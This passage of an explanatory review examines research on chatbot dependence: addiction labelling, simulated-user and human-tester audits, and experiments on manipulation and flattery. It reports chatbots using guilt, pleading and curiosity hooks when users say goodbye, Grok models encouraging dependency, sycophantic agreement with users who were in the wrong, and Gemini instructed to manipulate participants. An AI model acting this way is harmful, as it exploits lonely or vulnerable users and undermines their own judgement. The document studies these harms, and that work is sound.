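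To check the labels, the researchers sampled 40 interactions and hired six annotators with master's degrees in computer science or psychology. Three of them judged each interaction. The annotators' average kappa, which also covers their judgements about harms, was 0.77. The model's accuracy against the human labels was 0.80 for signs of addiction and 0.93 for harms. The harms task was easier because the annotators only had to say whether a sentence the model had already written was right, whereas for addiction they chose the signs themselves.

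The accuracy of 0.80 is not comparable to the slightly lower figure for agreement among the humans, because accuracy is not corrected for chance. The check was also small. If 0.80 means 32 correct out of 40, the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 90%.

Errors of this size can badly distort a count of something rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 interactions show withdrawal, and that a model correctly labels 80% of those and 80% of the rest. It finds 40 of the 50 real cases, but also flags 190 interactions that show no withdrawal. The study would report withdrawal in 23% of interactions when the true figure is 5%, and only about one flag in six would be right. To correct for this, researchers need separate error rates for each sign, and estimating those rates takes far more than 40 examples.

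The labels may also not match the concepts they are named after. In one post, a user wrote that they were blushing and could not concentrate at work after sending an AI companion a picture of a burrito. Agarwal and colleagues present this as an example of both mood modification and salience, but it could equally describe someone with a new crush. Salience in Griffiths' model means that an activity dominates a person's life, and one distracted afternoon is weak evidence of that. The team also replaced tolerance with "attachment to chatbot", although a person can be attached to something without needing more and more of it. Human annotators can make the same mistakes as the model if they use the same definitions, so close agreement between them does not show that the labels are right.

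### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Shen and colleagues believe their findings show that chatbot addiction is a distinct phenomenon. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* calls the study the first to make a strong case for this, but acknowledges that chatbot addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis. The researchers accept that psychologists should not turn everyday habits into illnesses, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* notes that chatbots share features with established behavioural addictions, including constant availability and fast, personal feedback. These features make addiction plausible but don't prove it, since many useful things are also fast and always available.

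A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* is more sceptical. Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their co-authors examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they concluded these bonds can be meaningful, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers describe a wide range of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

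The reviewers define attachment and problematic use strictly. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, feels secure enough with them to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Kirk and colleagues' sadness ratings cover only the last of these. For problematic use, the reviewers look for loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, or continued use despite real harm, so relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not qualify by itself.

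By this standard, the Reddit study offers weaker evidence than its title suggests. Its most common symptom, salience, is the one that best fits harmless enthusiasm. The 63 entries describing conflict and the 45 describing relapse are better evidence because they involve damage and failed attempts to stop. They are still brief, unverified accounts, and nobody examined the writers or followed them over time.

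The review has limits. Dolan reports that the original search records did not survive, so the authors rebuilt their list of studies and do not claim it is complete. Two of the 12 studies were preprints without peer review. Some were about robots, and their results may reveal little about a chatbot that can play any character on request. The search stopped at the end of 2025, before Shen and colleagues presented their work. Addiction could also be real even though the 12 studies failed to demonstrate it, particularly if few of them looked for it in the people most likely to have it.

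Both sides could therefore be right about their own evidence, since some people do report losing control over their chatbot use and nobody has yet shown that they have a distinct disorder. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a term other than addiction for lasting emotional bonds with responsive software, but adopting it would not show whether people have lost control or come to harm.

The criteria for gaming disorder could be adapted to test for dependence on chatbots. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases requires impaired control over gaming, growing priority over other activities, and continued play despite negative consequences, typically for 12 months. Researchers could recruit regular chatbot users without mentioning addiction, then have clinicians who hadn't seen their questionnaire scores interview them using equivalent criteria. The clinicians would interview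 the same people a year later, and the researchers would compare the answers with usage logs, sleep, and attendance at school or work. If some users met the criteria throughout the year and were doing worse than equally heavy users who did not, Shen and colleagues' case would be much stronger.

Showing that the addiction is a distinct condition would take more evidence. In 22 of the Reddit entries, users mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, fantasising so excessive that it disrupts daily life. One had struggled with it long before downloading Character.AI and said the app made it far more intense. The chatbot might have created a new problem for this user or given an old one a better outlet. If such people recovered when their daydreaming or depression improved, or moved to games and films as soon as they gave up the chatbot, the older condition would be the better diagnosis. If the loss of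 control was specific to chatbots and remained after the other problems had eased, that would be the evidence of a distinct addiction that the reviewers found missing.

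## Simulated users and testers who pose as users

Clinicians can interview people whose chatbot use has already caused problems, but developers and regulators also want to know in advance how a chatbot will treat someone who is lonely or in distress. Researchers can have a language model play such a person or ask a human tester to pose as one. Both methods avoid testing on vulnerable people, but they measure only how the chatbot behaves, not how it affects users.

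### A conversation between two models

To run a simulated test, researchers write a persona with a background, a way of writing, a vulnerability and an aim. A language model plays this persona in conversation with the chatbot under test, usually for a set number of turns (a turn is one message and its reply). A judge, either another language model or a clinician, then scores the replies against written criteria. If the judge is a model, the researchers should also compare its scores with scores given by people.

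One persona in CoMPASS, the test by Singh and colleagues, is Ray, a 58-year-old retired engineer whose wife has died. He opens with small talk about finding something to do. In some conversations, the model playing Ray has instructions to act increasingly attached to the chatbot. Ray first thanks the chatbot for more than its usefulness, later says he feels a real connection, and finally treats it as one of the most important relationships in his life. In the control conversations, Ray has the same history but shows no affection, so the researchers can separate the chatbot's response to attachment from its response to a widower.

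The other personas are a student, an office manager who writes fiction, and a lawyer with a difficult friendship. The team left out minors, partly because judges might apply a different standard to them. Each persona follows five trajectories. In three of them the user escalates in one way only, by treating the chatbot as human, by becoming attached to it, or by handing decisions over to it. A fourth combines all three, and the fifth is the control. The researchers ran each combination five times on eight models that consumers could use free of charge in April 2026:

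4 personas × 5 trajectories × 8 models × 5 trials = 800 conversations

Conversations could last up to 12 turns, but most ended sooner because the simulated user could stop once the chatbot had firmly refused or conceded everything. The judge scored each reply on seven signals, from 0 (sets a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the behaviour). In one reply that scored a 3, Grok 4.1 Fast told the user to "come to me first" and said it was always available.

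The table gives the average change in score per turn when the user escalated in all three ways at once.

| Model | Accepting human traits | Affection | Encouraging dependency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.34 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.17 |
| Grok, older fast version | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5 nano | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
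| GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

In the Gemini and Grok models, all three failures grew, and acceptance of human traits and affection grew about twice as fast as encouragement of dependency. A score rising by 0.34 per turn would cross the whole scale in about nine turns. The two Claude models became slightly less encouraging of dependency as the user pressed harder. Singh and colleagues ran no significance tests on these slopes, so small differences between models mean little.

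The simulated user asks for more at every stage, so the score could rise because the messages get harder, even if a long conversation does not itself make the model less resistant. To test the effect of length alone, researchers could send the same late-stage message at turn 2 and at turn 10, after an otherwise neutral conversation, and compare the replies.

### When two judges disagree

Singh and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, score every reply. The models' overall scores for the 800 conversations had a rank correlation of 0.80, which many researchers would accept as good agreement. But in 10 of the 24 comparisons between a single form of escalation and the control, the conclusion depended on which model did the scoring. In seven of those, the two models' scores showed effects in opposite directions.

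The judges used the bottom of the scale differently. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 52.4% of replies a 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 8.9% a 0 and mostly chose 1 instead. Suppose one judge scores a cautious reply 0 and an affectionate one 2, while the other scores them 1 and 2. Both rank the replies in the same order, but the gap between the second judge's scores is half as large. The worst model's average was 7.1 times the best model's by Claude Sonnet 4's scores and 2.4 times by GPT-5.2's.

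Both judges ranked the eight models in nearly the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of any gap between models. The team had no human raters, so it is unclear which judge is closer to human opinion. Claude Sonnet 4 was both a judge and the simulated user, and it may miss the same problems in both roles.

### SIM-VAIL and its check by doctors

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested more severe vulnerabilities and asked doctors to check the scores. Their system, SIM-VAIL, pairs each of five vulnerabilities with each of six aims a user might have. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which here means fear of abandonment and a constant need for reassurance. The aims are to have a harmful belief confirmed, get help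 with a risky plan, get reassurance, grow close to the chatbot, play down symptoms, and glorify suffering. The team ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, with instructions to stay in character while trying to provoke a failure. Each conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Judge models then scored the chatbot's conduct in whole conversations and in single turns, from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

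Chatbots gave concerning replies most often to users with psychosis or mania and least often to users with OCD. They mostly handled OCD safely, but did worse when the same user wanted closeness or help with a risky plan. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, fastest with mania and psychosis. The increase came earlier and was sharper when the user sought dependence or glorified an extreme state. Some conversations worsened gradually, others went wrong just after the first turn and stayed that way, and a few recovered.

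Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether a single message could change the course of a conversation. They replaced the first chatbot reply that scored 7 or more on the ten-point scale with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unedited copy, which is a small effect. Rewriting the user's preceding message to be calmer also made the chatbot's next reply safer, so some of the rise in concern depends on how hard the simulated user pushes.

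Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest of the nine chatbots, with an average score of 1.02, and xAI's Grok 4 was the worst. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the user and scored the individual turns, and the team found that judges were more lenient towards replies from the same model. When GPT-5 took over as user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.90. That was still below GPT-5's original score of 3.02, but the comparison is rough because the team did not repeat the other eight audits with the new judge.

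For the clinical check, 27 doctors in Britain and the United States rated 375 single exchanges without seeing the judge's scores. A doctor's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with another doctor's. The judge therefore agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor did, though agreement between doctors was only modest.

Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the study rated a third of the full conversations and agreed with the judge more closely, but he had also helped write the personas. The 27 doctors saw one message and one reply at a time, so their ratings cannot confirm the judge's assessment of harm that builds up over a conversation.

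### Checking a test against users

Ibrahim and colleagues checked their five-turn test of human-like behaviour against users' impressions in an experiment with 1,101 people. Each participant talked for 10 to 20 minutes to either a more or a less human-like version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and then rated how human-like it was.

The more human-like version received an average rating of 4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the other version. The paper reports this as 14.9% higher, which fits the gap as a share of the five-point scale. Relative to 3.25, the increase is about 23%. The published test statistics imply that a random participant from the human-like group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

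Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and a program estimated how far they wrote about it as if it were a person. The difference was statistically significant, but the same calculation gives only about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. People who readily agreed in a questionnaire that the chatbot seemed human wrote about it much as everyone else did.

This is still the strongest human check on any of the three tests, because random assignment shows that the chatbot's behaviour changed what people thought of it, though not that they grew attached. The experiment compared two deliberately extreme versions of one model, so it does not show that users would notice the smaller differences the test finds between ordinary models.

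### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulators cooperated too readily, gave all their details at once and seldom complained about mistakes. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human behaviour and judgement, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. The human participants were also following a script, so they may have behaved differently from a customer who has lost money on a ticket.

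*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by starting with 1,000 real conversations and having seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation. Six of the simulators were general-purpose models told to act as users, and their averages ranged from 309 to 2,102 words. Simulated users also expressed more joy, gave more praise and revealed more about their relationships and plans.

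Oversharing could distort a test of dependence. A lonely person may mention only that the weekend was quiet, so a chatbot has to notice the pattern over several conversations. A simulated user is more likely to explain that she has no friends and talks to nobody else. A chatbot that misses subtle signs of isolation could then pass the test.

Simulated users may also react differently when a chatbot disagrees with them. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. He compared the user's next message with what a simulator wrote at the same point. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back after 27.1% of both. The gap in sensitivity is the difference between those two effects:

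(27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points

The GPT simulator responded mostly to whether the chatbot was factually right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator, which was supposed to hold the same belief, explained why it was wrong. Two larger Claude models reacted to disagreement about as much as people did, but one of them pushed back after half of all challenges. A simulator can therefore match how strongly people react to disagreement while getting the overall rate of pushback badly wrong.

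Huang's finding matters for tests of dependence because a good reply to an attached user often contains a mild challenge, such as a suggestion to ring a friend. The user might agree, argue or leave. If the simulator's reaction depends little on the challenge, the rest of the conversation is a poor guide to what would happen with a person. Real users were also more likely to leave after a challenge, which simulators seldom did. However, Huang's conversations were not about companionship, and another language model labelled the reactions.

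Under the CoMPASS instructions, the user never takes the chatbot's advice to heart. Ray may politely acknowledge a suggestion to see more people, but he must keep escalating. This is a reasonable way to test a chatbot against a very determined user, but it cannot show how many real widowers would have taken the suggestion.

### What simulators can still be used for

Simulated users are better at ranking chatbots than at predicting individuals. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four versions of a chatbot, including about their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in the same experiment, using that person's profile. The simulation reproduced the participants' overall ranking of the four versions, but it predicted each person's choices far less well than that person's earlier choices did. It also raised different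 topics than the participants did, and its choices depended more on the order in which the answers appeared.

The human participants preferred versions that agreed with them more and invited a closer relationship. A simulator that reproduced this preference perfectly would rate highly the behaviour that a test of dependence should catch. Researchers can still use simulated users to produce the conversations, as long as they don't treat the simulated users' satisfaction as a sign of safety.

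*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when testing how well an assistant helps with a task. The case for using them to test emotional support is weaker. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) criticises existing simulators for portraying mostly cooperative people, and trains one on posts from Reddit support groups so that it can also resist advice or hold back information. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses a simulator trained on real users' messages, and what the simulator reveals depends on how the chatbot behaves. Chatbots built for role-play were the most immersive but scored near the bottom on that test.

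Asking experts whether a simulated conversation looks real is a weak check. The doctors in SIM-VAIL rated the simulated user's messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% clearly artificial. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another mental health test, warns that clinicians may be comparing such messages with what patients say in therapy, whereas people are usually much more direct with chatbots. In the five-turn test by Ibrahim and colleagues, raters found the simulated user more human-like than the chatbots it talked to, but they had no real user's messages for comparison. A message can also be believable on its own even if few people would send it at that point in the conversation.

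### What a simulated user cannot do

For research on dependence, the most serious problem with simulated users is that they have no life outside the conversation. They don't lose sleep, cancel dinner with a friend or feel lonelier in the fourth week than in the first. Whether a simulated user writes that it misses the chatbot or fills in a loneliness questionnaire, its words follow from its instructions and the conversation so far, so researchers can't learn anything about loneliness from them.

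A simulated user also does not decide whether to come back, which is the main thing researchers want to measure in a study of compulsive use. The CoMPASS instructions allow Ray to open a new turn as though days or weeks had passed, and they make continuing the default, so he would return to a dull chatbot as reliably as to a captivating one. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) identifies the same fault in a widely used customer-service test, where the set-up fixes the simulated customer's willingness to go ahead.

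Longer simulations don't solve this. Singh and colleagues simulated one 36-turn conversation, in which the older Grok model called the user "my beloved" and supported a choice to live entirely for the chatbot. This is alarming, and a 12-turn test might have missed it. But the user was scripted to be devoted from the beginning, so the conversation isn't evidence that Grok would make anyone devoted.

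### Human testers in a role

A human tester can respond to unexpected replies and use the finished app, including the age checks, memory and notifications that most simulated tests miss. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that human testing is labour-intensive and hard to standardise, and that testers may settle into a few familiar tactics. Two testers playing the same unhappy teenager will write different messages, so their results may differ even if the app treats everyone alike.

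Consumer and child-safety groups often use this method. In April 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, published tests of the AI companion apps Character.AI, Nomi and Replika that it ran with Stanford researchers. Adults posing as teenagers had sexual conversations with the companions and received dangerous advice from them, and the organisation concluded that nobody under 18 should use such companions. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America led a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform that presented themselves as licensed therapists.

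A small audit can prove that a safeguard can fail. If a company promises that its app will not start romantic role-play with minors, one well-documented conversation in which it does is enough. The tester should keep the whole transcript, including unsuccessful attempts to elicit the role-play, and record the date, the app version and the age given to the app. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the app started the role-play unprompted or only after an hour of persuasion.

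An audit is much weaker evidence of how often something happens. Suppose a tester has 30 conversations and the chatbot behaves badly in ten. Because the tester was looking for failures, these conversations are not a random sample of what teenagers write. Even if they were, the estimated failure rate of 33% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 53%. Finding no failures is also inconclusive, because after 30 conversations without one, the true rate under those conditions could still be almost 10%.

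Testers can learn more by repeating the same script on accounts that differ only in stated age. If the app flirts with the supposed 14-year-old as often as with the adult, its protections for minors are not working in that situation. Testers can use the same method to check other behaviour, such as how a companion app replies to a goodbye. The method cannot show how a real 14-year-old would have felt or whether she would have kept talking.

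### Developers' own tests

Developers also test for emotional reliance before they release a model. In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to GPT-5's system card, its report on the model's safety tests. On a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard rose from about 50% to about 97% after an update. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for later models. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, from December 2025, focuses on conversations about suicide and Claude's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

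These results come from scoring replies, and neither company's figures measure dependence in human participants. Clinicians helped OpenAI define good replies and grade samples of them, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The rise to 97% shows that the updated model follows OpenAI's rules much more closely on those conversations.

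## Short experiments on manipulation and flattery

A developer's rules for good replies depend on assumptions about how replies affect people. Researchers can test some of those assumptions on volunteers in a single sitting. They usually start by looking for a tactic in real products and counting how often it appears, so that they don't test one that no product uses. They then randomly assign people to receive either the tactic or an ordinary reply, and compare the two groups to see whether the tactic changes behaviour.

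### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, applied this design to the moment when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all by searching conversation logs for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. Goodbyes are therefore fairly common, and software can easily detect them.

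For the audit, GPT-4o played a user of six companion apps. After four exchanges of small talk, the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the chatbot's reply. They did this 200 times for each app, which gave 1,200 replies. The paper's abstract describes these as real farewells, but only the replies came from real products, while the user's messages came from GPT-4o and the prepared list.

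Two members of the team sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. About 34% made the user feel that they were leaving too soon, 21% implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 20% pressed the user to answer a question. Another 16% hinted that the user would miss something, 13% described physically holding the user back, and 3% ignored the goodbye. The shares total more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

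Manipulative replies made up 59.0% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31.2%.

These rates don't show that the companies designed the tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users create many of those on Character.AI. A character written as a jealous boyfriend might beg the user to stay because that is his role. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from training. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and was the only one of the six apps without paid extras. It shows that a companion app can let people leave,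 though one exception isn't enough to establish that commercial motives explain the difference.

### What people did after the reply

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with an ordinary goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could end the conversation at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

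A separate group of 1,137 adults only read a goodbye and a reply, imagined they were using the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the average results of the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds before leaving | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
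| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The hint was the most effective, with a very large effect on the number of messages sent (*d* = 1.31). The paper reports that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. This is correct for messages, but it makes the effect sound larger than it was, because hardly anyone replied to the ordinary goodbye and so a small absolute increase produced a large ratio. On average, participants who saw the hint stayed 82 seconds longer and sent about three more messages of roughly five words each.

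Part of this effect may have little to do with manipulation. When a chatbot says it has one more thing to tell the user, the user has to reply to find out what it is, whereas an ordinary goodbye ends the conversation. Researchers could separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving the conversation open by adding a group that receives an open-ended but harmless reply, such as an offer to save a recipe the user had mentioned.

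De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants how they had felt when the reply arrived, and used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the tactics' effect came through each feeling. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the increase.

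The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The team randomly assigned the chatbot's replies but could not randomly assign participants' feelings, which participants rated only after the conversation had ended. Someone who had asked about the one more thing might have reported curiosity because they remembered asking. Politeness may also have kept people there. One person whose arm the chatbot had "grabbed" offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". In a sample of the continued conversations, the researchers judged that 42.8% of participants had answered courteously and 75.4% had repeated that they were leaving.

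Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the hint with an ordinary goodbye after five or 15 minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well after both, so it doesn't depend on the user having grown attached. It raised people's curiosity but barely changed their enjoyment.

The results on stopping use suggest that companies can't rely on complaints to reveal the most effective tactic. Pleading, demanding an answer and role-played restraint all made readers more inclined to abandon the app, but the hint did not. Readers rated the hint as more manipulative than the ordinary goodbye, so they noticed the tactic but didn't mind it enough to leave. However, they were imagining a single exchange with a fictional app, and a real user who saw such hints repeatedly over two weeks might be much less tolerant.

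### Flattery and the willingness to make amends

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models before testing its effect on people.

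They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In every post, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the models had to give a one-word verdict. This makes the figure hard to interpret, because a coin toss would also have sided with the writer about half the time. To show a bias towards the user, the test would also need posts where the forum had sided with the writer. The results on general requests for advice are more convincing because the models wrote full answers. They endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than human advisers did.

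The choice of human advisers is also open to dispute. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments show cause and effect but questions their method. Meng's questions include whether highly rated online comments and expert responses are a suitable human standard, according to Simanaitis Says (2026). The researchers acknowledge in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human standard is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

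The experiments on people don't depend on that standard. In the most realistic one, 800 adults recalled a conflict from their own lives. To limit distress, Cheng and colleagues accepted four fairly minor kinds: crossing a boundary in a relationship, interfering in someone else's business, excluding someone, and making someone uncomfortable. Each participant discussed their conflict over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

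Participants then used a scale from 1 to 7 to say how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to improve the situation and change something about themselves. Those who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points (about 25%) more in the right, and their willingness to make amends was 0.49 points (about 10%) lower.

The fall was larger, at 28% and 21%, in two experiments where people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. When these participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Using a warmer or more neutral tone, or telling people that a human had written the reply, made no detectable difference to their judgements.

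The experiments can't show how much of the gap flattery caused, because they had no neutral version for comparison. Flattery may have hardened people's views, criticism may have softened them, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear whether being less willing to make amends was always bad. A crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

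After the live conversations, participants also rated the flattering model's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But each participant used only one version, so nobody chose between them, and the other version was instructed to condemn what the participant had done. A model that responded attentively and disagreed on one point might have scored just as well as the flattering one.

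The study's title uses "dependence" to mean this greater trust and intention to return, not distress at separation or loss of control. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) quotes Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist who was not involved in the study, comparing sycophancy to the addictive feedback loops of social media. Flattery could work that way, but what people say about future use after one conversation is weak evidence that it does.

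### Attempted and successful manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two measures of manipulation: propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, how often those tactics work. The Google DeepMind team tested its company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments on public policy, investment and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

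Participants first gave their opinion, for instance on a proposed policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two groups then discussed the topic with Gemini for at least five turns while the model argued for one side. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics with one group and not to deceive the other, but gave it the same hidden goal for both. A third group read cards that favoured one side. Everyone then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a donation. The organisations, investment funds and food supplements were fictitious, which the researchers revealed afterwards.

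An automated judge counted manipulation attempts by searching the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The rates were higher in conversations the team generated without human participants, so a test that relied on simulated users might have overestimated how often the model tries to manipulate people.

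Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make Gemini more successful. In the policy experiments, both versions of Gemini were better than the cards at changing opinions and winning petition signatures. The two versions did not differ significantly, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. In the investment experiments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing opinions or persuading people to stake their bonus. In the health experiments, it reversed more opinions than the other version or the cards. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

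The measure of success includes honest persuasion, so someone who changed their mind because of a good argument counts the same as someone the model frightened into it. Comparing Gemini with the cards also mixes the effect of manipulation with the advantages of a conversation, in which the model can answer questions. Comparing the two versions better shows what the instruction to manipulate added, and that comparison mostly found no clear difference.

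Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics accompanied success. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged another group. The researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. The model may have used guilt only when someone was already resisting.

The farewell experiments did assign tactics at random, and they show how misleading a count of attempts can be. Suppose one app complains about leaving too soon in 30% of its replies to goodbyes, while another hints at one more thing to say in 15%. If users responded as the participants did, the extra messages per goodbye would be:

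first app: 0.30 × (0.98 − 0.23) ≈ 0.23

second app: 0.15 × (3.60 − 0.23) ≈ 0.51

The second app makes half as many attempts but gets more than twice as many extra messages. A benchmark that predicted how long people stay by counting manipulative replies would therefore rank the two apps in the wrong order.

Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful in itself, even when it fails to change what a person does, because it bypasses the person's reasoning. On this view, a chatbot that tells a lonely user it will suffer without her has behaved exploitatively even if she laughs and closes the app.

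### The limits of a single session

Random assignment lets these experiments show cause and effect, and they are quick enough to repeat on a new model before it goes out of date.

The artificial setting could have biased the results in either direction. A participant who says goodbye because the instructions require it has not decided to leave, and may be happy to continue. But someone doing paid online tasks may be keen to start the next one, and so be harder to keep than a user relaxing at home. Many participants repeated that they were leaving, which suggests that the tactics did work against some people's wishes.

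None of these studies measured dependence. One session can't show whether someone starts to miss the chatbot, loses sleep over it or tries to cut down and fails. Testing whether a tactic becomes more or less effective with repetition takes trials lasting weeks. The hint might stop working once users learn that the "one more thing" is never worth hearing, or they might get into the habit of checking. The participants were also adults with no existing bond with the chatbot under test. In ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Lee, a co-author of the sycophancy study, suggests that the findings could matter even more for teenagers, but her team did not test any. Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship, romance and mental health to later research.

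Longer engagement isn't harmful by itself, either. Flattery could also damage a friendship without lengthening the conversation, which was fixed at eight rounds for every participant in the live sycophancy experiment. A short experiment could get closer to measuring harm by asking people, before they say goodbye, what they plan to do next. The researchers could then contact them the following day to ask whether they did it and whether they were glad they had stayed.

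## Randomised trials that last for weeks

Two large trials published in 2025 followed people through about a month of regular conversations with a chatbot. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one, and the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the other. Both teams randomly assigned participants to chatbots that behaved in different ways, to test whether the chatbot's manner changed people's loneliness, attachment or mental health. Neither team randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so the trials are better suited to comparing kinds of chatbot than to showing how using any chatbot affects people.

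### Voice, text and topic

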